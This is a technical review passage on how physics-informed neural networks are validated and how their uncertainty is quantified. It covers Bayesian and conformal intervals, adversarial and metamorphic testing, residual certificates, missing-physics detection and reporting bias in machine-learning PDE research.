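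Zhou and colleagues provide an example with a neural network. In their reaction problem with the wrong cosine term, 40 noisy readings gave a coefficient of 0.2305 ± 0.0196, and the reaction term was off by 36%. With the 80 noise-free readings described earlier, the stated uncertainty was less than a tenth as large (±0.0017), but the error in the reaction term was 42%. Adding a discrepancy term in the noisy case reduced the error to 7%. With that term, their plots show the errors within two standard deviations and a wider band for the reaction than with the correct equation. A Bayesian PINN with a discrepancy term had an error of 11% and also gave reliable intervals.

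Learning the noise level from the data offers partial protection, because a mismatch between the model and the data can raise the noise estimate. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* shows this with a model that lacked one element of a simulated blood circulation, fitted the data poorly and overestimated the noise. A higher noise estimate widens the intervals for new readings, but the error from a missing process does not average out over many readings as noise does. *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018) warns that treating such mismatches as independent noise can produce excessive confidence around biased values.

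### When a narrow interval is justified

A narrow interval is sometimes right. If a rod really is insulated, and its diffusivity and starting temperature are known exactly, the heat equation determines its temperature everywhere, so no further measurements are needed. Landgren and Taylor (2025), in *Predictions with limited data*, argue on these grounds that overconfidence in a Bayesian PINN can be "a natural feature and not a bug", and that standard measures of overconfidence are unsuitable for such networks.

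Their argument uses the shape of the loss near its minimum. For a network with one adjustable weight, it reduces to

variance of the output ≈ T × (sensitivity of the output to the weight)² / curvature of the loss

where T sets the noise level. A strongly weighted equation makes the loss rise steeply on both sides of the minimum, so the curvature is large and the variance is small.

This explains why the intervals are narrow, but it does not justify low coverage. If the physics fixes the answer and the network has found it, even a very narrow interval contains the true value, so coverage is high. Landgren and Taylor tested their own networks on a surface from theoretical physics whose solution has two branches. The intervals contained the reference values too rarely at every stated level on one branch and at most levels on the other. The intervals were also overconfident for two simpler equations.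 The encoded equations were correct in all these tests, so missing physics cannot have been the cause.

A narrow interval is justified only if the equation, its coefficients, and its boundary and initial conditions describe the real system accurately and together allow only one solution. The network's error in solving them must also be smaller than the interval. Landgren and Taylor propose a ratio to help distinguish justified from unjustified confidence. Its numerator measures how sharply the equation and conditions respond to a change in the output, and its denominator is the network's variance. They interpret a high ratio as a sign that the confidence comes from the physics.

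However, the ratio cannot show that the confidence is justified. The numerator comes from the encoded equation, so it contains no information about a missing term. The denominator is the variance, which is the quantity in doubt, and a variance that is too small for any reason raises the ratio.

One of their examples, u″ + eᵘ = 0 with u equal to zero at both ends of a unit interval, also fails the requirement of a single solution. This is Bratu's problem, which has two exact solutions, one peaking at about 0.14 and the other at about 4.09. Yet the ratio was around 1,000, and they describe the solution as heavily constrained by the physics. A network could have a narrow uncertainty interval around either solution, although the physics does not favour one. Their ratio may be more useful as a warning, since high confidence needs some other explanation where the equation and conditions barely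 constrain the output.

### Different functions that predict equally well

Inverse problems often have more than one solution. In *Uncertainties in Physics-informed Inverse Problems*, Mototake and Sasaki (2025) call it structural uncertainty when several functions would fit even unlimited, noise-free data. They distinguish this from uncertainty due to finite or noisy data and from uncertainty due to the true law lying outside the model. They check for structural uncertainty before training by testing whether there are enough independent equations to determine the unknowns. The check requires the PDE to be linear in the unknown function.

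They applied it to simulated turbulence of the kind found in fusion reactors. The unknown was the Hamiltonian, a function that governs how the turbulence moves and changes. It depends on the position *x* and on the wavenumber *k*, which describes how closely spaced the ripples are. At each point, the PDE gives one equation for two unknowns, the slopes of the Hamiltonian in *k* and in *x*. Call these slopes p and q, and suppose the equation at one point is

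2p − 3q = 1

Then p = 2 and q = 1 is a solution, but so is p = 5 and q = 3, and there are infinitely many others.

To remove this freedom, they added the geometric constraint that the Hamiltonian has the same value at *k* and −*k*. The mirror point then gives a second equation for the same two slopes. If that equation is p + q = 3, the only remaining solution is p = 2 and q = 1. This fails if the turbulence is itself symmetric, because the mirror point then repeats the first equation. Otherwise, the data and the constraint determine the Hamiltonian up to an added constant.

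Mototake and Sasaki ran 30 trials with a penalty for breaking the symmetry and 30 without it. A similarity of 1 means the estimated function has the same shape as the true one, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

| Training | Similarity to the true Hamiltonian | Prediction loss on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| With the symmetry penalty | 0.45 ± 0.29 | 5.46 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Without it | 0.06 ± 0.09 | 2.58 × 10⁻⁸ |

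The unconstrained networks predicted better, with less than half the loss, but their Hamiltonians barely resembled the true one. Comparing the two methods by their predictions would therefore have led to choosing the one with the wrong physics.

The paper labels the ± figures as standard errors, but for the similarities, a standard error of 0.29 over 30 trials implies a standard deviation of about 1.6, which is impossible for a quantity between −1 and 1. These figures are more likely to be standard deviations. If so, the improvement is clear, but the constrained results varied widely, and their average of 0.45 is still far from full recovery. Training did not reliably find the answer, even though it is unique in theory.

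The constraint helped because the simulated Hamiltonian was symmetric. If a real plasma lacked this symmetry, the constraint could single out one wrong function. Mototake and Sasaki therefore recommend giving physicists the estimates for every strength of the constraint, instead of choosing one strength by prediction error.

A Bayesian PINN could in principle reveal this kind of ambiguity through a wide posterior, but Mototake and Sasaki note that there is no agreed threshold for how wide it must be. The width also depends on the prior. Shih, Jiang and Liang (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Extended Fiducial Inference*, point out that users need additional information to find a prior that gives intervals containing the true value as often as claimed. They make the same criticism of dropout, a less compute-intensive method that randomly switches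 off parts of the network and measures how much the output changes.

### Ensembles, error bounds and evidential networks

The simplest alternative is an ensemble, in which the user trains several networks from different random starting weights and treats the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. The spread reflects variation between training runs and, to some extent, gaps in the data, where the networks are freer to differ. But physics missing from the equation adds nothing to the spread, because all the networks share that equation.

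An early attempt to represent poor training came from Graf, Protopapas and colleagues (2022), in *Error-Aware B-PINNs*. They noticed that a standard Bayesian PINN could be confidently wrong if it was badly trained or used outside its training range. Their remedy was to calculate a limit on the solution error from the residual and add its square to the variance. For the equation u′ + 3u = f, with an exact initial value at x = 0, the limit is

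error at x ≤ e^(−3x) × ∫₀ˣ e^(3z) |residual at z| dz

If the residual never exceeds 0.3, for example, the error never exceeds 0.1. The program can calculate the residual anywhere without measurements, so the method also works outside the training range. Graf and colleagues trained networks between 0 and 2 and tested them up to 4. Their plots show reasonable intervals even for networks that had made only 10 passes through the training points, but they give no coverage percentages. They had no such limit on the error for Burgers' equation, so they added up residuals over time instead. They acknowledge that this did not fully capture the effect of poor training.

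The method assumes the equation is known exactly. On the leaking rod, a well-trained network leaves no residual in the incomplete equation, so the extra variance is zero.

Evidential methods get an interval from a single trained network. The network usually returns four numbers at each point, which describe a probability distribution for both the value and the noise. Tan, Wang and McBeth (2025) built the loss for a PINN from these numbers and added a term that regulates the predicted uncertainty. In their tests, the evidential PINN's coverage was closer to the stated level than that of a Bayesian PINN. The evidential PINN also responded more to noise in the data and kept more closely to the boundary conditions. But the physics part of the loss is still the residual of the encoded equation, so if that equation lacks a term, only a mismatch with measurements could widen the intervals.

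### Conformal prediction and the source of its calibration data

Conformal prediction measures the network's errors on readings that were not used in training and makes the intervals wide enough to match, without modelling the sources of error. Suppose an engineer keeps back 19 readings, and the largest mismatch between prediction and reading is 3 °C. If a twentieth reading comes from the same source, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest mismatch. The new mismatch therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding 3 °C, so an interval of ±3 °C around the prediction has at least 95% coverage.

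The argument holds even if the network or the equation is wrong. *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) states that the argument requires only that the calibration readings and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability.

Yu, Ho and Wang (2025), in *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, used this to correct the intervals of other methods. They divided each mismatch by the original method's uncertainty estimate, found the multiplier that gave the required coverage, and scaled the intervals by it. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals on a steady Allen–Cahn equation and on the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a single frequency. "Distance" methods estimate uncertainty from how far a point is from the training data, measured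 either between the inputs themselves or between the network's internal representations of them.

| Equation | Original method | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen–Cahn | Direct distance | 100% | 96% |
| Allen–Cahn | Distance inside the network | 84% | 95% |
| Allen–Cahn | Dropout | 42% | 97% |
| Allen–Cahn | Bayesian, variational inference | 99% | 94% |
| Allen–Cahn | Bayesian, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76% | 95% |
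| Helmholtz | Direct distance | 100% | 95% |
| Helmholtz | Distance inside the network | 12% | 92% |
| Helmholtz | Dropout | 99% | 95% |

The remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance, since the tests used only 100 points for Allen–Cahn and 200 for Helmholtz. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) similarly reports 89.1% coverage against a 90% target, using 200 calibration samples.

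Yu and colleagues took their calibration and test values from the exact solution of the encoded equation and added noise, so their results show that conformal prediction can correct for noise and poor training but do not test missing physics. For the leaking rod, suppose a PINN predicts a peak of 0.821 after two hours and the thermometer noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. If the engineer calibrates with artificial readings from the heat equation, they differ from the predictions only by noise, and the 95% interval is about 0.78 to 0.86. If the readings come from repeated experiments on the real rod, each differs from the prediction by around 0.52, and the interval is about 0.27 to 1.37. This interval contains the true peak, 0.302, even if the engineer never suspected a leak. It is too wide to be a useful prediction, but its width would alert the engineer to a problem.

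The calibration readings must also come from the conditions in which the model will be used. If the engineer fits the diffusivity to the single hump and calibrates on more readings from the same hump, the mismatches again reflect only noise. For the rod that starts with a hump and a dip, the interval is then about −0.03 to 0.05, which excludes the true peak of 0.167.

Adding the residual to the calculation doesn't solve this. *Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) widens the interval wherever a neural operator violates its encoded equation, by the factor

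1 + λ × |residual|

where λ is a constant chosen by the user. This can help if violations of the equation accompany large errors. But for a network that perfectly solves an incomplete equation, the factor is 1 everywhere.

The paper also explains why an earlier version was withdrawn. A theorem in that version claimed that, for models connected in a chain, coverage would hold up if the inputs reaching each model had nearly the same distribution as the correct ones. In the counterexample, inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and two stages should each leave the number unchanged. The first stage wrongly returns 3 − x, so 1.2 becomes 1.8. Its outputs are still spread evenly between 1 and 2, so the second stage receives the expected distribution, but the coverage at the end is zero. For coverage to hold, new inputs must therefore resemble the calibration inputs, and the relationship between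 the inputs and the errors must also stay the same.

Even when the data are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) states that it does not apply to a particular input or to predictions beyond the range of the calibration data. Yu and colleagues also developed a version that adapts the interval width to each location, but its guarantee still holds only on average across locations. Intervals with 95% coverage overall could contain the true solution everywhere except near a shock that occupies 5% of the domain.

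## What adversarial evaluation finds that ordinary validation misses

A model can pass its tests on average and still fail badly in one place. It can also pass because the tests leave out the same physics as the model. Adversarial evaluation searches for the conditions under which a model is most wrong instead of sampling typical ones. The searches that researchers have tried are good at finding where a network solves its equation badly, but they can find missing physics only if the tester uses information that the model's makers did not, such as a new measurement or a rule that the real system obeys.

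### How test data can share the omission

Ordinary validation compares predictions with data held out of training. For a PINN, those data usually come from a conventional solver given the same equation. *PINNeval* (von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer, 2026) proposed a standard for such tests in November, with ten reporting items that include the network's design, the optimiser, the loss weights, the collocation points, the numerical precision and the variation between runs. It measures accuracy by relative error, which is the size of the difference from the reference solution divided by the size of that solution. A study must specify its PDE, but none of the items covers whether the PDE describes a real system.

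That is reasonable for a standard meant to compare training methods, but a good score does not show whether the equation leaves out any physics. For the leaking rod, a conventional solver given the heat equation without the leak returns the same peak as the PINN after two hours, 0.821. The PINN's error measured against that solution would be zero, even if the solver used a finer grid.

Real measurements can hide an omission too if they all come from one regime, as the readings from the rod's single hump did.

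An average over a few points can also hide an error that the data could have revealed. McShannon and Dietrich trained networks for cavity flow at a Reynolds number of 600, documented the number as 400, and compared the networks' predictions with benchmark values at 17 points along the centrelines. In one group, the error in the vertical velocity was 23.9% for the wrong networks and 23.2% for the correct ones. Across all groups, the wrong networks' errors were 1.0 to 1.8 times as large as the correct networks' errors, although the two sets of predictions differed by 28% over the whole box. The benchmark is a simulation of two-dimensional flow, so even a perfect match would not show whether the end walls of a real box affect the flow.

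### Four things a tester can vary

| What varies | What the search looks for | Can it expose a missing process? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A change in the input that produces a wrong change in the output | Only if knowledge from outside the model sets the expected change |
| Evaluation points | Places where the residual is large | No |
| Coefficients | Wrong values that the usual checks would miss | No, because every term stays in place |
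| Whole terms | Terms whose absence the usual checks would miss | Yes, for processes that someone has listed |

### Changing the inputs

Adversarial testing of neural networks began with image recognition. A common technique, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), calculates how the error responds to each input and moves every input a small distance ε in the direction that raises the error:

new input = input + ε × sign(slope of the error with respect to that input)

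Suppose a model has 100 inputs, and moving any one of them by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01. If all 100 move by that amount in random directions, the effects mostly cancel and the output typically changes by 0.1. If FGSM sets the directions, the effects add up and the output changes by 1. Tests with random noise can therefore greatly understate the worst case.

Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh (2022), in *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation*, used physical knowledge to guide the search. They tested two neural networks trained on flight-test data, neither of which was a PINN. One predicted an aircraft's angle of attack from data on 1,338 steady flight conditions, and the other predicted the skin temperature of a heated wing from only 90. Experts wrote rules for how the output should respond, in the form "if this input rises and that one falls, the prediction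 should rise". A suitable rule might be that a heavier aircraft needs a larger angle of attack at the same speed and wing settings.

For each real flight, the program searched nearby conditions for the largest violation of a rule. It used particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of trial points moves through the possible inputs, each drawn towards the best point it has found and the best the group has found. This exposed far more violations than a genetic algorithm or random sampling. Ben Braiek and Khomh's university group, with Reid, an engineer at the manufacturer Bombardier, then trained the networks further on these cases, which made the predictions more consistent with the rules. Because the rules came from experts and not from the flight data, this kind of search can reveal physics that the networks failed to learn from the data, but only effects that the experts thought of.

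In a broader study, *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation* (July 2026), Zhang, Song and colleagues tested models from climate science, quantum chemistry, fluid dynamics, nuclear physics and wireless communication. They found that small, structured changes to the inputs could destabilise predictions in all five fields, and that the pattern of failure differed between them.

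*Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024, preprint) reports errors for a PINN that predicts airflow around a wing section. Its inputs are the position, the flow conditions and 12 numbers that describe the wing's shape. The researchers moved the points on the wing's surface by 3% and compared the predicted pressures with a conventional solution in six cases. The error was generally below 10% with random shifts, but almost always above 10% with FGSM shifts of the same size, reaching 20% in some cases.

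These figures probably overstate the network's error. Moving a point off the surface changes the correct pressure, but the reference values appear to have stayed those of the original points. Even an exact solution would then show some error, especially since FGSM tends to move points in directions in which the pressure changes quickly. The test on methane molecules had a better control because the researchers recalculated the energies and forces with a quantum-mechanical program after shifting the atoms by about 1%. The network still deviated severely from the new values.

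Sensitivity to small changes is also a poor guide to missing physics. In the middle of the leaking rod, moving 3 cm along it changes the predicted temperature by only 0.4%. The network would look very robust, but its prediction is 2.7 times too high. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Materials*, found something similar in a model that predicts the forces between atoms. They moved the atoms of 200 materials slightly and measured how much the predictions varied. The correlation between this variation and whether the model failed on the material was 0.039, which is indistinguishable from zero.

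### Checking how outputs should change

Metamorphic testing compares a model's outputs with one another, so the tester does not need to know the right answer. If a channel and its inflow are symmetric, for example, turning the input upside down should turn the predicted flow upside down. This is a test of the model only if the rule really applies. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, therefore require a rule to meet four conditions before anyone uses it:

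1. It has a basis in physics or in how the software should work.
2. The change to the input meets the rule's preconditions.
3. The boundary conditions still make sense after the change, and the tester can match the new output to the old one.
4. The permitted violation is larger than the error of the measurement itself.

The result can be a pass, a fail, or a finding that the rule did not apply, the numerical error was too large, or the evidence was inconclusive.

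Li and colleagues' main example was a network that predicts flow past a cylinder on an irregular grid, with a typical error of only 2% for one time step. The cylinder in the original test case was slightly off centre, so exact mirror symmetry did not apply. They then built a symmetric channel without a cylinder, where two predictions that should have matched under mirror symmetry differed by 110%. Six trained versions of the network all failed on each of three inputs. These failures show that the network had not learned the symmetry, which its 2% error did not reveal. The empty channel was unlike anything in the training data, so the 110% doesn't show how large the violation would be in normal use.

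The conditions also prevented a false alarm. For fast flow around a wing, Li and colleagues rejected a test that requires equal volumes of air to enter and leave each small region. The air's density typically varied by a factor of 2.25 across the field, so a correct prediction would have failed the test.

They then planted ten faults in the cylinder software, and the tests caught five. Conservation checks caught faults in the boundary conditions and a gross scaling error, while the symmetry check caught a swap of the two velocity components and a fault in the grid's connections. But no test caught an error that multiplied the output by a constant, even a factor of four. The tests also missed a fault that set the vertical velocity to zero everywhere, because the result is perfectly symmetric. When the fault zeroed the velocity at only 99% of the grid points, the tests caught it every time,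 because it broke a rule about relabelling the points.

The evidence on PINNs is more limited. Li and colleagues trained 15 PINNs for Burgers' equation and 15 for the heat equation. All 30 passed a conservation check, but 13 of the Burgers networks and only 7 of the heat networks passed a check that responds to boundary errors.

The faults that escaped had the same symmetries as the tests, and an omission can escape in the same way. Doubling the leaking rod's starting temperature should double every later temperature, but this and mirror symmetry hold with or without the leak, so neither test can detect that a model omits it. The test rule can also omit the leak. If heat only diffuses along a rod, a rod twice as long takes four times as long to cool by the same fraction. The predictions of PINNs trained on the heat equation for the two lengths would fit this rule, and a tester who also assumed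 perfect insulation would count that as a pass, even though the real rods, which leak heat, don't fit it.

### Bounding the residual over a region

Testing a residual at many points gives only a lower bound on its largest value, because the residual may be larger between those points. A certificate gives an upper bound that holds at every point in a region.

For example, suppose the residual is x² − x for x between 0 and 1. Over this range x² lies between 0 and 1, and −x lies between −1 and 0, so their sum must lie between −1 and 1. The residual's size therefore cannot exceed 1. Repeating the calculation separately for each half of the range lowers this limit to 0.75, and using quarters lowers it to 0.5. The true maximum is 0.25, so each limit is too high but still valid, and the limit gets closer to the true maximum as the pieces get smaller.

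In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024) apply a more efficient version to trained PINNs. Their program encloses each curved function in the network, and its derivatives, between straight lines. It combines these lines layer by layer to get limits on the output, its derivatives and finally the residual. It then repeatedly splits the piece of the domain where the limit is furthest above the sampled values, up to two million times. The table shows the largest squared residual for four networks.

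| Equation | Largest of 10,000 samples | Largest of 1,000,000 samples | Certified limit | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The last equation describes a contaminant that spreads through groundwater while some of it sticks to the soil. With 10,000 samples, the network seemed to satisfy the equation almost perfectly, but with a million, the squared residual was about 19,000 times larger. The region where the network fails must be very small. If it filled one part in 100,000 of the domain, 10,000 random samples would miss it about 90% of the time, and a million would almost never miss it.

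A large worst-case residual does not always mean a bad solution. The upper limit on the Allen–Cahn network's residual is 10.84, but its average solution error was 0.0079. Eiras and colleagues found that the largest residual and the largest error were correlated during training on Burgers' equation, but they offer no formal guarantee about the solution error.

Like any residual, the certificate applies only to the encoded equation. McShannon and Dietrich point out that a network with a small certified residual can still encode a wrong coefficient.

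### Searching for the worst coefficient

*Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* describes a search over the cavity's Reynolds number, whose correct value was 100. McShannon and Dietrich trained networks at values from 35 to 200 and, among those with a training loss below 0.01, looked for the one whose prediction differed most from that of a network trained at 100. The network trained at 40 differed most, by 128%, with a loss of 0.004. A prediction of zero everywhere would have differed by 100%. Every network trained below 100 met the loss limit, but many of those trained more than 5% above 100 did not.

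In this example, the loss was low but the output was very different, and the wrong coefficient probably explains only part of that difference. In conventional simulations, the flow is steady with one main eddy at Reynolds numbers of both 40 and 100, so the two exact solutions should differ by much less than 128%. A single run at a Reynolds number of 50 differed from the correct network by only 13%, although its coefficient was almost as wrong. The equations also determine pressure only up to a constant, which could inflate the difference if the comparison included pressure.

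The search also tends to select an unusually bad run, because it takes the worst of many single runs. To see how much of the 128% comes from the coefficient, one could repeat the run at 40 with several random starts and compare the results with conventional solutions at 40 and 100.

Even so, the result is a useful warning about the loss limit. A limit of 0.01 would have accepted a network whose output differed from the correct network's by more than an output of zero everywhere would. A search like this can show which coefficients need the most careful measurement, but not whether a particular coefficient is wrong.

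### Removing whole terms

To search over terms, a tester can start from the most complete equation available and delete one term at a time. After each deletion, the tester refits the remaining coefficients and repeats the usual validation. If the incomplete equation passes, the validation cannot detect that omission.

Refitting the remaining coefficient after deleting a term from the equation is essential. Suppose an engineer has the full equation for the leaking rod and deletes diffusion instead of the leak. If the leak's coefficient stays at 0.5 per hour, the predicted peak after two hours is 0.368 instead of 0.302, a difference that a thermometer would detect. If the engineer refits the coefficient, it rises to 0.599 and the prediction is exact again. Readings from a single hump would therefore not reveal that either process was missing.

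The evidence so far comes from individual deletions, not systematic searches. For example, Ma and colleagues deleted terms from Burgers' equation. Musah deleted a source term, but this tested the network's design.

Most tests for omitted physics do not need a neural network, because the fault is in the equation. A tester can add a process that the modellers left out and measure how much the predictions change, using an exact formula or a conventional solver to avoid variation between training runs. Adding one process at a time may not be enough, because two omitted processes can cancel, as when a rod loses heat through its sides but gains it from an electric current. With ten candidate processes, testing every pair adds 45 tests to the 10 single changes.

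### A test plan for omissions

These methods suggest a plan for finding out which omissions a model's validation could detect. It has five steps.

1. **List the processes.** Write down every process in the equation and every process left out, with the reason for leaving it out. For the rod, the second list might contain heat loss through the sides, a diffusivity that changes with temperature, and heat carried away by the thermometers.
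2. **Delete and add terms.** Refit the coefficients each time and check whether the existing validation notices the change.
3. **Choose conditions that separate effects.** Where two processes can stand in for each other, as diffusion and the leak did, look for an experiment that changes their relative contributions.
4. **Plant known omissions.** Generate artificial data that include a process missing from the model, and count how often the planned tests detect it. Include data with nothing missing, to measure false alarms.
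5. **Measure the real system.** Settle the tests and their thresholds before looking at the new data.

The third and fourth steps are easiest to see with numbers. A one-metre rod's hump decays at a rate of π²D + k, where D is the diffusivity and k the leak, while a two-metre rod's decays at π²D/4 + k. Measuring both rates gives

k = (4 × long rod's rate − short rod's rate) / 3

Suppose each measured rate has a standard error of 0.01 per hour. The estimate of k then has a standard error of about 0.014. If the engineer reports a leak whenever the estimate exceeds 0.0226, a perfectly insulated rod causes a false alarm 5% of the time. With bell-shaped errors, the detection rates are:

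| True leak (per hour) | Experiments that report a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 0.01 | 18% |
| 0.02 | 42% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

The leak of 0.5 would be obvious, but the experiment would miss a leak of 0.02 more often than not. Leaving out the smaller leak makes the predicted peak 4% too high after two hours and 62% too high after a day. An engineer who needs predictions for a whole day should therefore plan a more precise experiment.

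Researchers have tested parts of this plan separately, but the plan as a whole is a proposal.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| List the processes | Inference. Li and colleagues record the assumptions behind each rule, but did not measure whether such records reveal missing physics. |
| Delete and add terms | Partly tested. Deletions have measurable effects, but using them to judge a validation procedure is inference. |
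| Choose separating conditions | Shown by calculation for the rod. Choosing them for a complex system is inference. |
| Plant known omissions | Tested in simulation, by McShannon and Dietrich for wrong coefficients and by Fock for a missing reaction. |
| Measure the real system | Long-established practice, but untested as the last step of this plan. |

In the simulations, Fock's test could miss a stronger reaction after detecting a weaker one, so a tester should plant each omission at several strengths. Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. McShannon and Dietrich's 12 detections out of 12 for a 2% error are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

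### Unrealistic cases, cost and shared blind spots

Critics often object that the worst cases in adversarial testing would never happen, which is a fair objection to some uses of FGSM. If the errors at 100 surface points are independent, the chance that they all fall in the most harmful direction is negligible. Ben Braiek and colleagues addressed this by restricting their search to combinations of altitude, speed and temperature that an aircraft could meet. They also cite the US rule that aircraft equipment must work under all foreseeable operating conditions, including rare ones. The objection is even weaker when the model omits a physical process, because a missing process usually acts in the same direction every time. For example, a leaking rod always loses heat.

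The methods differ widely in computing time. An FGSM test takes little more than a few extra evaluations of the network. The certificates took between 3 and 28 days on a laptop, although three of the networks had each trained in less than half an hour. Searches over coefficients or terms require training a new network for every setting. The wing PINN took 18.8 hours to train, so 20 variants would take more than two weeks on the same hardware. That is a good reason to do the deletions with a conventional solver where one is practical.

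Basu and Chakraborty's complete audit cost $18.13, but this figure should not be taken as typical. A database already held the reference calculations for their materials, whereas a PINN user may have to pay for new experiments. Failures were also so common that random sampling found a failure more than 90% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty did run new quantum-mechanical calculations to check 20 of the failures. All 20 converged, and in the 18 that allowed a direct comparison, the forces were typically about 12 times larger than the model had predicted.

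Testers may share the modellers' blind spots, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Li and colleagues asked three language models to act as experts and widen their list of rules. The models proposed 25 rules, but a panel of other models kept only four, none of them a new kind of rule. More testers with similar knowledge may therefore add little. Comparing independently built models can help if they make different errors. The three models that Basu and Chakraborty compared gave almost uncorrelated forces on the same 5,000 materials, so their results often differed. But PINNs trained on the same incomplete equation would give the same wrong answer. People from another discipline, or those who run the equipment, are more likely to name a process that the modellers missed, although this too is inference.

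### Classical verification and independent experiments

Searching for high residuals and certifying their limits are part of what Roache called verification, or solving the equations right. Eiras and colleagues compare their limits to the tolerances of conventional solvers. For a simple problem, older methods can check a PINN's solution with less computation. An engineer can solve the rod's heat equation on successively finer grids until the answer stops changing, then compare it with the PINN's. Certificates are more attractive when a conventional solution takes a lot of computation and the user needs a guarantee at every point.

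None of this provides information about the real rod, but an experiment does, even if nobody suspects the right process. Testing the networks against the rule that a rod twice as long takes four times as long to cool can't reveal the heat leak, but testing real rods against it can. If heat only diffuses, the one-metre rod after two hours and the two-metre rod after eight hours should have cooled to the same fraction of their starting peak. The real fractions are 0.302 and 0.015, so the engineer can see that the heat equation is incomplete without knowing the diffusivity or having a theory of what went wrong. The rods must be tested in the condition in which people will use them, because a carefully insulated sample would obey the rule.

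## How such errors pass into published and deployed work

Several people usually have a chance to stop a wrong model before anyone relies on it, including the person who trained it, the reviewers of the paper that describes it, and the engineers who adapt it to their own equipment. No one seems to have measured how often they would catch a plausible but wrong PINN, which would require planting known omissions in models and counting how many go undetected. There is evidence, though, about which results researchers publish, what they test, and how one error can reach many models.

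Extra checks can be worthless if they share the same errors. Suppose three checks each catch half of all wrong models. If the checks are independent, one wrong model in eight passes all three. If all three compare the model with the same conventional simulation, they pass or fail together, and half of the wrong models pass. If that simulation also uses the model's incomplete equation, the checks do not detect what the equation omits.

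### Which results reach print

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examines claims about speed, not wrong equations, but its results show how unfavorable findings can go unreported. McGreivy and Hakim looked for every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid equation and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard method. They considered a comparison fair if it tested both methods at equal accuracy or equal running time and used an efficient standard method. Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules. When they repeated ten of the comparisons against stronger standard methods, the standard method outperformed machine learning in seven.

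That count leaves out PINNs because standard methods were already known to outperform them on forward problems. This made PINN papers a useful test of selective reporting. McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled 60 PINN papers that solved fluid equations, and assumed that the researchers who wrote them knew PINNs were slower than standard methods.

| Papers | Number | Speed comparison in the abstract |
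|---|---|---|
| Other machine-learning methods, claiming to win | 76 | 61 (80%) |
| PINNs | 60 | 5 (8%) |

The contrast is somewhat unfair, since a paper could enter the first group only if it compared speeds somewhere. Still, only 7 of the 60 PINN papers (12%) reported such a comparison anywhere. In a broader sample of abstracts about solving PDEs with machine learning, 220 of the 232 that mentioned results gave only positive ones, and none gave only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim consider this evidence, but not proof, of reporting bias.

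In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy describes a failure that went largely unreported. As a doctoral student in 2019, he took an example from the original PINN work and replaced Burgers' equation with a simple form of the Vlasov equation, which describes how plasma particles move. The output looked nothing like the exact solution. After extensive tuning he got something that looked correct, but no amount of tuning worked on a slightly harder plasma problem. A friend at another university had also failed to get good results. McGreivy presented his failures only as a poster at an obscure conference.

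McGreivy could see that his first outputs were wrong because he knew the exact solution. Someone solving a new equation might tune the network until the output looks plausible and then stop. McGreivy's account is one person's recollection of early experiments, so it is weak evidence of how often PINNs fail today.

Since then, researchers have built shared test suites and begun to repeat published work. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, found that the choice of test can decide which method looks best. Across the 18 tasks of one suite, eight of the 11 PINN versions came first on at least one task. They also reran the original code of a neural operator and got errors 1.8 to 40 times larger than the published ones on every non-trivial case. However, their own version of another well-known operator was more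 accurate than the original paper had reported.

*A Scoping Review of Physics Informed Machine Learning for Wave Propagation Modeling* (2026) did the same for the original PINN experiments and released its code with a table of the old and new errors. Comparisons can still mislead. Von Bargen and colleagues point to an earlier comparison that left out quasi-Newton optimisers as impractical for its test problems, although L-BFGS, the usual optimiser for PINNs, is a quasi-Newton method.

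These changes make it easier to find networks that solve their equations badly. They help much less with finding equations that leave out relevant physics, because the test suites mostly do not check whether the equation is correct.

### What the application studies tested

*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 studies that detect faults in equipment, assess its condition or predict how long it will last. About half concern lithium-ion batteries or bearings. The models include PINNs, networks trained on simulated data, and networks with a physical law built into their structure.

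The studies consistently reported better predictions with physics than without, but only a minority ran a clear ablation, which removes the physics and keeps everything else the same. Most compared an elaborate new model with a simple older one, so the gain could have come from a larger network or more careful tuning. Five studies added physics in more than one way, and none tested the additions separately.

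Braun and colleagues also describe a case in which test data leaked into a model's physics. Abiria and colleagues (2025) predicted the fatigue life of 3D-printed alloys with a network that included two laws of metal fatigue. They fitted the laws' coefficients to the complete data set before setting some of it aside for testing, so the fitted laws already contained information from the test data. This gave the model an unfair advantage over purely data-driven ones. Braun and colleagues name only this case in their review, but they warn that any model with fitted physical coefficients is open to the same mistake.

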